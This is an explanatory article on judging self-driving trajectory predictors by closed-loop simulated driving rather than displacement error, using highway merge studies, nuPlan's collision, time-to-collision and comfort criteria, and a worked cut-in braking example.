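# Judging trajectory predictors for self-driving cars by simulated driving

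## What a trajectory predictor does and what it means to call one valid

A trajectory predictor is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car needs these forecasts because its manoeuvres take time, and a gap in traffic that is open now may close before the car reaches it. Researchers have mostly ranked predictors by how closely their forecasts match recorded traffic. Some now put the predictor in a simulated car instead, let the car drive, and judge the predictor by whether the car avoids collisions, rides smoothly and makes progress. A predictor can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a claim that a predictor is "valid" is unclear unless the reader knows which test is meant.

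### From sensors to steering on a slip road

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline of modules that runs from perception to prediction, then planning, then control. A highway merge shows what passes between these modules. Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, built a predictor for merges in which the car under test, called the ego vehicle, has to move from a single-lane slip road onto the main carriageway. Suppose a van is coming up behind the ego vehicle in the nearest lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

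Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of tracked objects, including the van with its position and speed. The predictor takes these tracks and the lane layout and produces a sequence of future x-y positions for each vehicle. In the model of Mozaffari and colleagues, the input at each time step is a list of 28 features: the van's own motion, its distances to as many as ten vehicles around it, and the width and type of the lanes. The model handles one vehicle at a time and treats the vehicles' futures as independent, which is a simplification because a van that brakes usually makes the car behind it brake too. It can start predicting after 0.4 seconds of observation, whereas earlier learned predictors needed two seconds or more, in which time the van covers at least 60 metres.

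The planner then chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. In this study, it searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises with hard steering, throttle or braking, with closeness to the road edge and to other vehicles' predicted positions, and with departure from the target lane and its normal speed. Without that last term, the planner could choose to stop on the slip road. The control stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the whole process repeats a fraction of a second later with new observations.

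The forecast therefore affects how the car drives only through the planner. If the predictor forecasts that the van will hold its speed, the planner will probably choose to pull in behind it, but if the forecast is that the van will brake to make room, the planner may choose to pull out in front.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all time steps of the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

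$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

$\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the actual position, and $T$ is the number of steps. A constant-velocity predictor, a common baseline, assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. If the van brakes at 2 m/s², the forecast is 1 metre too far ahead after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. Over those three steps, the ADE is 4.7 metres and the FDE is 9 metres.

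A driver may do any of several things, so most modern predictors are multimodal, meaning they give several possible trajectories for each vehicle, each with a probability. Researchers usually score these predictors by minADE, the ADE of whichever trajectory came closest to the vehicle's actual path, typically out of six. Suppose the predictor adds a second trajectory in which the van brakes at 1.5 m/s². This trajectory is off by only 1.2 metres on average, so minADE is 1.2 metres, whatever probability the predictor gave it. If that probability was one in ten, a planner that uses only the most probable trajectory would still plan for a van that never brakes.

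All these scores come from open-loop evaluation, in which the predictor sees a few seconds of recorded traffic and forecasts the rest, and nothing acts on the forecast. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that the public prediction competitions require a single forecast per vehicle and scenario, whereas in a moving car the predictor runs continuously. In closed-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle drives on the forecasts in simulation. If it pulls out in front of the van, it makes its next observation from there, and a bad forecast can lead it into situations that never occurred in the recording. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, make the same distinction for learned driving models. Such a model produces one fixed trajectory from an initial observation in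 open loop, whereas the simulator queries it again at every step in closed loop.

Sources use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "open-loop simulation" to mean replaying recorded traffic that does not react to the car. Bouzidi and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic, but they call their test closed-loop because the ego vehicle used the forecasts to drive. Their usage is more helpful for judging a predictor because it depends on whether anything acted on the predictions, regardless of how the surrounding traffic behaves.

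### Three meanings of "valid"

A predictor may be valid *as a forecast*, meaning that its output matches recorded motion within some displacement error. This is easy to check and reproduce. But the recording shows only one of the things the van's driver might have done, and the driver did it in response to the original car. Once a simulated ego vehicle merges earlier or later than that car did, the recorded future is no longer the correct reference for judging the prediction.

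It may be valid *as a driver model*, which means that the simulated van behaves as human drivers do. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, set out this meaning for controllers that predict how other drivers will respond to the car's own actions. They ask whether the model picks manoeuvres that people pick in the same situation, and then whether it carries them out with human timing and safety margins. Displacement error cannot establish this. They give the example of a model that predicts a collision with a vehicle in the next lane, where the error is small because the predicted path may lie only a short sideways distance from the path the human drove. Human-like behaviour can also score a large error, for instance when the model has the van yield where the recorded driver kept going.

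A predictor can also be valid *in use*, meaning that the car relying on it drives acceptably. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee this, and mediocre ones can be enough if the planner leaves wide margins.

Siebinga and colleagues connect the last two meanings. They treat the controller's ability to operate safely on the model's predictions as perhaps the most important factor in the final conclusion, and they accept that a model far from human behaviour can be "good enough" if the controller can handle its errors. They still want developers to measure and report how far the model deviates from human behaviour, because another team may use it with a controller that tolerates errors less well. This is a fair argument against relying on simulated driving alone, since a result obtained with one controller may not hold with another.

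### Acceptance by driving performance

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, give a formal version of validity in use. Let $s$ be a scenario, meaning a road layout with the starting positions and states of all the vehicles. The predictor $P$ turns its observation of $s$ into forecasts $P(s)$. A planner $\pi$, which stays the same for every predictor under comparison, turns scenario and forecasts into the path the ego vehicle actually drives:

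$$\tau_{\text{ego}} = \pi(s, P(s))$$

A function $R(\tau_{\text{ego}}, s)$ then gives the drive a number. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) uses the average of normalised scores for safety, comfort and efficiency, and Da and colleagues follow it, with collisions, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and travel time as the raw quantities. The predictor's score is the expected value of $R$ when scenarios come from a distribution $D$:

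$$\bar{R}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[R(\pi(s, P(s)), s)\big]$$

Da and colleagues need this only to rank predictors, and a ranking always has a winner, however badly the winner drives. To call a predictor acceptable one has to add a threshold $c$, fixed beforehand, and require

$$\bar{R}(P) \geq c$$

The formula does not determine $c$, which has to come from a judgement about how much risk and discomfort is tolerable. A high average score can also hide crashes. If a car scores 0.95 in 48 scenarios and crashes in two, scoring zero in each, its mean is still 0.91.

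The score also depends on the simulator, which the notation leaves out. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle observes, plans, moves a little and then plans again, and the simulator computes every vehicle's new position between one plan and the next. A fuller way to write the score would be $\bar{R}_{\pi, M, D}(P)$, where $M$ is the simulator. Saying that a predictor passes therefore means that it passes with a particular planner, in a particular simulator, on a particular set of scenarios.

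This distinction matters because the other ingredients make a good deal of difference. Bouzidi and colleagues ran the same predictors with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving. It scores each drive from 0 to 1. One planner used only the most probable trajectory of each vehicle, while the other kept contingency plans for several. The table gives the nuPlan scores for three of their predictors: an oracle, which gives the planner the recorded future and so has zero displacement error; MTR, a neural network with 65 million parameters; and a kinematic predictor, which extrapolates present motion without using the map.

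| Predictor | Single-trajectory planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Kinematic | 0.697 | 0.748 |

At a threshold of 0.75, MTR passes with the contingency planner and the kinematic predictor just fails. With the single-trajectory planner, everything fails, including the perfect forecast. MTR and the kinematic predictor score the same with the single-trajectory planner but differ by 0.07 with the contingency planner. With only fifty scenes, differences of a few hundredths could easily disappear in a larger sample, but every learned predictor in the study scored at least 0.12 higher with the contingency planner, which is harder to attribute to chance.

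The choice of scenarios can change the result just as easily. Bouzidi and colleagues note that most recorded driving consists of cars standing still or holding a steady speed, where almost any predictor is adequate. They kept only scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were at some point on course to reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. Testing on unfiltered recordings would probably have made the weak predictors look better. The recorded traffic in their simulator could not brake for the ego vehicle, and reactive traffic might have avoided some of the collisions. The simulator also supplied the positions of all road users directly, so the result does not cover perception errors.

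### Models that predict the ego vehicle's own path

Some papers use "trajectory prediction" to mean predicting the ego vehicle's own path. In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimisation in Neurotrajectory Prediction*, Galván and Stapleton (2023) trained networks on a simulated highway to output a sequence of the ego vehicle's x-y positions about two seconds ahead. This output is closer to a plan than to a forecast of traffic, although their definition is worded much like the one Mozaffari and colleagues give.

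Galván and Stapleton also introduced their own definition of a "valid model" because error scores alone could not rule out dangerous driving. The predicted positions must spread more than 2 metres to either side, about what a lane change takes. They must also end more than 40 metres ahead and not veer consistently to one side. These conditions exclude networks that never change lane or always drift left, but none of them concerns other vehicles, so a valid model could still steer into one. In the best of their first five experiments, 168 of 300 models qualified.

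*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also evaluates the ego agent's own path, although its title suggests a closed-loop test of traffic forecasts. It reports collision rates and distance errors for that path at every half-second up to six seconds. A low collision rate there is evidence about the model's driving, but it does not show that a separate planner could rely on the model's forecasts of other vehicles. The quickest way to tell which of these a paper tests is to check whose coordinates the model outputs.

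### Separate predictors in 2026

End-to-end systems make the distinction even less clear because they learn the whole step from sensor data to driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. In the narrow sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering. Many current systems still have recognisable parts. UniAD, an influential research design, has components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers organised them all around the final plan.

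Companies disclose their designs selectively, so it is hard to know how many cars still run a separate predictor. Bouzidi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modular systems "remain popular" because they are easier to interpret and validate. A year later, Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy, and point to Tesla, which replaced its whole driving stack with a single network in 2024. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned about competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for core driving and runs a classical safety stack alongside it. Researchers still commonly study separate predictors, but new commercial systems may not contain one.

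Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, sits in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the World Decoder that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) likewise lists driving actions and predictions of other agents as outputs of the same decoder. Engineers can still compare these predictions with recorded motion, but they cannot readily exchange the predictor while keeping the planner fixed, as the acceptance formula requires. A closed-loop test of such a car therefore evaluates the prediction and the planning together.

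## How a closed-loop test runs on a highway merge

A merge lasts several seconds, so in a closed-loop test the driving software and the simulator take turns dozens of times. The steps in each round follow the same order.

### One round of the loop

With the ego vehicle on the slip road and the van from the earlier example approaching at 30 metres per second, one round goes as follows:

1. The simulator gives the software the current position and speed of each vehicle, and the software adds them to a short history.
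2. The predictor extends each history into a forecast, for instance 25 future positions of the van at intervals of 0.2 seconds.
3. The planner searches for a path and speed that keep clear of the forecast positions and still bring the ego vehicle onto the main carriageway.
4. A controller turns the start of the plan into steering and throttle or brake commands, and a vehicle model computes where these commands take the ego vehicle.
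5. The simulator moves the other vehicles forward by one time step, either along their recorded paths or by a rule for how drivers respond.
6. The clock advances, and the next round begins from the new positions.

The ego vehicle drives only the first fraction of a second of each plan. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes the usual method, model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a model of the vehicle to find the best trajectory over several seconds, applies its commands for one sampling period, and then solves the problem again. Planning several seconds ahead stops the car from entering a gap that is about to close, and replanning lets it react when the traffic doesn't move as predicted. In many MPC designs, steps 3 and 4 are a single calculation because the optimiser outputs the steering and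 force directly.

The time steps are short compared with the forecasts. Mozaffari and colleagues used steps of 0.2 seconds and forecasts of five seconds. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks*, replanned every 0.1 seconds and looked three seconds ahead. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* uses steps of 0.5 seconds and forecasts of six seconds. At 30 metres per second, the van travels 3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 150 metres in five seconds.

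### Where errors build up

In a closed-loop test, a bad forecast makes the ego vehicle brake or steer slightly wrongly, and every later forecast and plan starts from the resulting position. After a few such mistakes, the car may be somewhere that no driver in the training data was, and learned models tend to be less reliable there.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* shows roughly how much this matters for a model that predicts the ego vehicle's own path. Frequent replanning gives such a model fresher information about the traffic, which should help, but each new plan also starts from a state produced by the model's earlier errors, and the recordings contain no examples of recovering from those. Training the model partly on its own simulated drives, rather than on recordings alone, lowered its collision rate at high replanning frequencies by up to 27.0%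 on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and by up to 79.5% at the dense intersections of another dataset, DeepScenario. A predictor of other vehicles might gain less from such training, since its errors affect the ego vehicle's motion only through a planner.

Forecasts that change from one round to the next cause a different problem. *Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic* (2023) notes that a slight change in a vehicle's predicted acceleration can switch the best plan from merging in front of it to merging behind. If the forecast for the van keeps wavering, the ego vehicle may speed up in one round and brake in the next. Displacement error does not measure this wavering. If one forecast puts the van a metre too far ahead and the next puts it a metre too far back, the average error is the same as if both had put it a metre too far ahead, but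 only the first pair is likely to make the planner switch plans. Bouzidi and colleagues list the consistency of forecasts over time among the factors that affect closed-loop driving.

Contingency planning reduces the problem. The planner in *Multimodal Manoeuvre and Trajectory Prediction for Automated Driving on Highways* (2023) computes one trajectory for each predicted future of the van, and all of these trajectories begin with the same commands. The ego vehicle can then wait for another observation or two before it commits to a gap.

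The predictor runs before the planner, so its forecast for the van cannot depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes cars overcautious in dense merges, to the point of getting stuck. A human driver would inch forward to see whether the van makes room. The paper's planner therefore samples many candidate paths for the ego vehicle and generates separate forecasts for each one. The paper also warns that such forecasting can make a car too aggressive if it predicts that everyone else will yield.

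### The German motorway recordings

Tests of highway driving need realistic starting positions and speeds, and much of the research takes them from two sets of drone recordings made in Germany. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of six stretches of motorway around Cologne. A drone beside the road is hard for drivers to notice, so it doesn't influence their behaviour, and from above no vehicle hides another. The set contains 16.5 hours of traffic, with 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes, or about one for every twenty vehicles.

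The recordings' limits carry over to any test built on them. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the recordings include no rain or darkness. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road, and the median vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds. If a predictor needs three seconds of history and its forecast is compared with the following five seconds, less than six seconds of the median vehicle's recording remain.

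The exiD dataset is better suited to merging because it covers motorway entries and exits. Moers, Vater and colleagues describe it in *The exiD Dataset* as recordings of "highly interactive" highway scenarios. According to Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)*, it has 92 recordings from seven sites, totalling more than 16 hours. Four of the sites have no speed limit, two have a limit of 100 km/h and one has a limit of 120 km/h.

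### A learned predictor against constant velocity

Mozaffari and colleagues at the University of Warwick used exiD to test whether a learned predictor improves merging. Tests like theirs are still uncommon. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) finds that researchers judge predictors by ADE and FDE and almost never by safety metrics.

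The Warwick team chose four sites where a single-lane slip road joins a main road with two or three lanes. They trained their predictor on 45 recordings and kept four for testing. The predictor is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of a sequence matter most for the output. It gives a probability distribution over the vehicle's displacement for each future step. Five seconds ahead, its root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) was 1.75 metres, compared with 2.82 metres for a model that assumes constant velocity.

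The planner then turns the forecasts into a potential field, a map of penalties that are highest where other vehicles will be. At a point that lies $\Delta x$ along the road and $\Delta y$ across it from a vehicle's predicted position, that vehicle adds the penalty

$$V = \frac{A}{(\Delta x / L_x)^{p} + (\Delta y / L_y)^{q}}$$

Here $A$ sets the size of the penalty, and the other constants set how quickly it falls off along and across the road. The field also includes a steep penalty near the road edge and a small penalty along each lane marking, which the car can cross. The formula takes one position per vehicle, so it doesn't use the predictor's estimate of its own uncertainty.

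An MPC controller adds this field to the planner's other penalties and finds the steering angle and the throttle or brake force that minimise the total over the planning horizon. The vehicle model tracks the car's position, heading, rate of turn, and forward and sideways speed.

For the driving test, the team took 97 merging vehicles from one recording and ran the planner with constant velocity, with the learned predictor and with the recorded future. They measured safety by inverse time to collision (lower is better), comfort by jerk, and efficiency by the force the car applied. The table gives the averages for all traffic within 50 metres of the ego vehicle and for moments when the other vehicles were within 3 metres of its planned path.

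| Measure | Traffic | Constant velocity | Learned predictor | Recorded future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse time to collision (1/s) | within 50 m | 0.2042 | 0.1855 | 0.1854 |
| | within 3 m | 0.1496 | 0.1209 | 0.1171 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | within 50 m | 4.87 | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| | within 3 m | 5.61 | 4.50 | 4.32 |
| Force (kN) | within 50 m | 9.13 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| | within 3 m | 12.65 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

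Overall, the learned predictor improved inverse time to collision by 9.15%, which corresponds to average time to collision rising from about 4.9 to 5.4 seconds. Jerk improved by only 1.02%. In the close traffic, inverse time to collision improved by 19.18% and jerk by 19.78%. The paper's text gives an overall improvement of 4.80% for force, but its table gives 1.53%.

The shape of the potential field helps explain why close traffic matters so much. If the penalty falls with the square of the distance, a forecast that puts the van 4 metres away when it will be 3 metres away makes the penalty 44% too low. At 30 metres, the same one-metre error changes the penalty by only about 6%, and the penalty itself is a hundredth of what it is at 3 metres. In one merge illustrated in the paper, the constant-velocity forecast had a large error along the road and also drifted into the lane to the right,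 so the ego vehicle braked harder and merged more sharply than it needed to.

The recorded-future column shows the results with a perfect forecast. Across all traffic, the learned predictor achieved nearly all of the safety improvement possible with a perfect forecast, even though its own forecasts were still well over a metre off at five seconds. The perfect forecast reduced jerk by only 1.4%, so no predictor could have made the ride much smoother with this planner, and the small comfort gain is weak evidence of the predictor's quality. With so little room for improvement in either safety or comfort, the test could barely distinguish this predictor from a better one.

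### What the surrounding traffic did

The results are limited evidence about closed-loop driving because the other vehicles probably did not react to the ego vehicle. Each scenario started from a moment in a real merge and lasted five seconds. At each step, the planner used "the corresponding time step of prediction" for the other vehicles. Mozaffari and colleagues describe no model of how those vehicles would respond to the ego vehicle, so the vehicles presumably followed their recorded paths, even when a real driver would have braked.

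It is also unclear whether the predictor made a new forecast at every step or only one at the start. If it made only one, the ego vehicle's movements never affected the predictor's input, and the test did not capture how errors accumulate over repeated forecasts. The study would then show how a planner drives on a fixed five-second forecast, which is useful but does not test the full closed loop.

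The sample is also narrow, since all 97 vehicles came from one site. The scenarios are not independent, because the team started them at different moments of the same merges. They sorted the results by distance from the ego vehicle's *planned* path, which depends on the predictor, so the close-traffic figures for the two predictors may come from partly different moments. The paper gives no margins of error or collision count. I would trust the direction of the close-traffic result, which is similar for all three measures, more than its exact size.

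### Planning with and without predictions

Researchers in Eindhoven tested whether predicting the motion of other vehicles helps at all. *Effects of using Motion Predictions in Automated Driving in Highway Lane Merging* (2024) compares simulated driving with and without predictions at several levels of automation. The scenarios include ordinary merging and traffic jams, on short and long ramps. Predictions made the merges safer, and the effect was clearer in more highly automated cars. They did not make the ride more comfortable, because the planner used them to choose faster trajectories with stronger acceleration.

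Safety improved more than comfort in both the Warwick and Eindhoven tests, but the reasons may differ. In Warwick, even a perfect forecast left jerk almost unchanged overall. In Eindhoven, the planner could have given a gentler ride but drove faster instead. With the same predictions, a planner that penalized acceleration more heavily might have given up speed for a gentler ride. The Eindhoven comparison also supports using predictions of some kind, but it doesn't show that they should come from a learned model.

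Later work in the same Dutch research project moved from simulation to a test track. Cursor's *Home stretch* reports on the doctoral research of Merlijne Geurts, who developed merging algorithms that take predictions as input. Her team ran a self-driving test vehicle alongside a human-driven Ford at a proving ground in Belgium. The algorithms worked, but the computation sometimes took longer than the team wanted, and some signals arrived late. A simulator can pause while the software finishes its calculation, so a simulated test includes such delays only if testers add them.

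### A planner that assumes good forecasts

Lu and colleagues tested their highway planner on a much larger scale, with 6,900 scenarios from highD and 591,213 planning cycles. A neural network proposes the ego vehicle's speed over the next three seconds. An optimiser then finds a sideways path through a corridor between the predicted positions of the other vehicles. The corridor must be at least 2.8 metres wide for a 1.8-metre-wide car, and the path must leave 0.3 metres between the car and the corridor's edges. The average cycle took 54 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds available.

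The planner succeeded in 97.0% of scenarios, meaning that it found a feasible path at every cycle until the end of the recorded scenario. An average scenario contained about 86 cycles, and the planner found a path in about 98.5% of individual cycles. If the failures had been spread at random, the planner would have succeeded in only about a quarter of the scenarios, so the failures must have clustered in a small number of difficult scenarios, roughly 200 in all.

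These figures are evidence about planning rather than trajectory prediction. The learned part predicts only the ego vehicle's own speed, and Lu and colleagues state that the framework assumes accurate forecasts of the surrounding vehicles. Its guarantee against collisions holds only if those vehicles follow their forecast paths. If a neighbouring car ends up half a metre closer than predicted, the 0.3-metre margin may not be enough. In the paper, the planner avoids a car that cuts in 7 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle, while a purely learned alternative crashes. But that alternative generates the ego vehicle's path directly, so the comparison is between two ways of planning. Measuring how much the forecasts matter would require rerunning the same scenarios with a realistic predictor and counting how many of the 97% still succeed.

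### When a learned predictor is worth having

Most vehicles on an open motorway hold their speed, so a simple forecast is hard to beat. On the highD dataset, Mozaffari and colleagues found that a constant-velocity forecast was slightly more accurate than their learned model one second ahead, with an error of 0.10 metres against 0.12, but less accurate at five seconds, with 1.76 metres against 1.15. A learned predictor is therefore most useful when the planner has to look several seconds ahead and other vehicles are close enough for a one-metre error to change the plan, as at a busy merge. For a car following its lane in light traffic, these figures give little reason to expect a noticeable difference between the two.

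Constant velocity is also a weak baseline. If a van brakes steadily at 2 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast is 9 metres off after three seconds, while a constant-acceleration forecast is exactly right. The truck controller in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) assumes constant acceleration and that each vehicle stays in its lane. If a vehicle is already changing lanes, the controller adds a "ghost" copy of it in the lane it is entering, so that the truck keeps clear of it in both lanes. A rule like this needs no training data and would have prevented the forecast from drifting into the wrong lane in the Warwick example. Some of the 9.15% might therefore be achievable without learning, but only a test against stronger simple predictors could show how much.

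The comparison also can't show whether a predictor has learned how drivers respond to a merging car. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) looked at 702 drivers in exiD who spent more than five seconds close behind a merging vehicle, and found that 55 (7.8%) changed lanes. A constant-velocity predictor will almost always fail to predict such a lane change before it begins. But if the traffic replays its recorded motion, those drivers change lanes at the moment that suited the original merging car, even if the ego vehicle merges earlier or not at all. The test then rewards a predictor for matching the recording.

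A predictor can beat constant velocity on average even if some drives end in a crash or at the end of the slip road. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) counted how often the car merged, got stuck or collided in 100 randomly generated merges, with traffic that followed a rule-based driver model. One of the planners was very safe but too conservative, and a safety score alone would have ranked it highly.

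## Collision, comfort and progress criteria

Most driving tests score comfort and progress as well as safety. Each criterion needs a definition that a program can apply, and small differences in that definition can change which predictor ranks first. Many current definitions come from nuPlan (2023), the benchmark Bouzidi and colleagues used, and several later benchmarks have copied them.

### Which collisions count

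A simulator represents each road user as a rectangle seen from above, and registers a collision when the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps another. Over $N$ scenarios, the collision rate is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the ego vehicle collides in scenario $i$ and 0 otherwise. This rate includes crashes that the ego vehicle could not have prevented. In log replay, where the traffic repeats its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, a following car will drive straight into the back of an ego vehicle that has slowed down. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, nuPlan for this reason penalises only "at-fault" collisions:

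| Collision | At fault? |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle hits something stationary | Yes |
| Front of the moving ego vehicle hits a moving road user | Yes |
| Side contact | Only if the ego vehicle is between lanes or at an intersection |
| Moving road user hits the ego vehicle from behind | No |
| Ego vehicle is standing still | No |

nuPlan's at-fault rule suits lane following better than merging. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a van on the main carriageway will brake, the ego vehicle may pull out in front of it and be hit from behind. nuPlan does not count this crash as at-fault, although a bad forecast caused it and most people would blame the merging car. A study of merging should therefore report the rate for all collisions alongside the at-fault rate.

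The rule can also be too harsh. Dauner and colleagues point out that the recordings contain only the road users the original car could see, so a vehicle may suddenly appear right in front of the simulated car. The resulting crash counts as the simulated car's fault.

### Near misses

Collisions are rare in a reasonably good system, so testers also measure how close the ego vehicle came to one. When it follows a slower vehicle at a distance $d$, the time to collision (TTC) is

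$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

and the minimum TTC is the lowest value during the scenario. nuPlan uses a version that also works for crossing traffic. It moves both rectangles forward at their present speed and heading, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and looks for an overlap within three seconds. If there is none, the TTC is infinite. The ego vehicle passes if the minimum stays above 0.95 seconds.

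The check covers vehicles ahead and crossing traffic, and it includes vehicles alongside only while the ego vehicle is between lanes or at an intersection. It ignores vehicles behind, so this criterion doesn't account for the van either. The original proposal for the benchmark, *NuPlan* (2021), included a measure of the time gap to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane during a lane change, but the 2023 scoring rules do not.

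Post-encroachment time (PET) would fill the gap. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one reaching it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

If the ego vehicle pulls out 15 metres ahead of the van and both drive at 30 metres per second, the TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the PET is half a second, which is uncomfortably short. PET also needs no assumption about future motion, since it uses only the vehicles' motion in the simulation. However, it can't measure a conflict in which one vehicle gives way and never reaches the shared patch.

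### Comfort limits taken from human driving

Comfort criteria limit the ego vehicle's acceleration $a$, jerk $j$ and yaw rate $\omega$, which is the rate at which its heading $\psi$ turns:

$$a = \frac{dv}{dt}, \qquad j = \frac{da}{dt}, \qquad \omega = \frac{d\psi}{dt}, \qquad a_{\text{lat}} \approx v\,\omega$$

The last expression gives the sideways acceleration that passengers feel in a bend. nuPlan checks six quantities:

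| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk (all directions combined) | 8.37 m/s³ |

If any quantity leaves its range at any moment, the car fails the comfort check for the whole scenario.

nuPlan's developers set these limits empirically from recordings of expert drivers. The limits therefore describe how hard people sometimes brake and turn, which is not the same as what passengers enjoy. Other researchers choose gentler values. For stops at traffic lights, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, treat braking of up to 2.5 m/s² as comfortable and 4 m/s² as the maximum.

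The recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and some limits have little effect at motorway speeds. At 33 m/s, turning at the yaw-rate limit of 0.95 rad/s would produce a lateral acceleration of 31 m/s², over three times gravity. The car would exceed the lateral acceleration limit at a yaw rate of only 0.15 rad/s, so the yaw-rate limit has no effect at this speed.

Limits taken from one place may not suit another. *Shift & Drift* (2026) applied nuPlan's default limits to human driving recorded in a region with different traffic, and concluded that these limits would penalise reasonable behaviour. The benchmark raises the longitudinal jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³. Other tools keep nuPlan's numbers. The one described in Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which evaluates open-source driving software, uses the same acceleration limits of −4.05 and 2.40 m/s².

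Replaying the human drive through the scoring program is a useful check on any set of limits. When Dauner and colleagues did this for 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the human drivers scored 99 out of 100 for comfort and 94 for time to collision (TTC). A predictor that leads to a TTC score of 94 therefore matches the human drivers on that criterion.

### A cut-in at motorway speed

A cut-in shows how a late forecast turns into a failed criterion. The ego vehicle drives at 33 metres per second (119 km/h), and a car at 22 metres per second enters its lane 40 metres ahead. The gap closes at 11 metres per second, so without braking they touch after 3.6 seconds. To match the other car's speed within a distance $d$, the ego vehicle needs a constant deceleration of

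$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed. If the predictor foresees the cut-in, the ego vehicle can start braking as the car enters the lane. If the predictor keeps forecasting that the car will stay where it was, the gap shrinks by 11 metres for every second of delay.

| Braking starts | Gap left | TTC at that moment | Braking needed | Tyre grip needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
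| As the car enters | 40 m | 3.6 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.15 |
| 2 s later | 18 m | 1.6 s | 3.4 m/s² | 0.34 |
| 3 s later | 7 m | 0.6 s | 8.6 m/s² | 0.88 |

The last column is the friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyre and road, which limits braking to about $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². Good tyres typically reach 0.8 to 1.0 on dry asphalt, but often only 0.5 to 0.7 on wet asphalt. A car that reacts three seconds late may narrowly avoid a crash on a dry road but will probably crash on a wet one. nuPlan would count the crash as the ego vehicle's fault because its front hits the other car, even though the other driver cut in.

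The required braking exceeds nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² once the delay passes 2.3 seconds. At 2.9 seconds, only 0.6 seconds more, it exceeds the grip of a road with $\mu$ = 0.8. A predictor that recognised the cut-in two seconds before the car crossed the lane marking would leave 62 metres, and braking at just under 1 m/s² would be enough.

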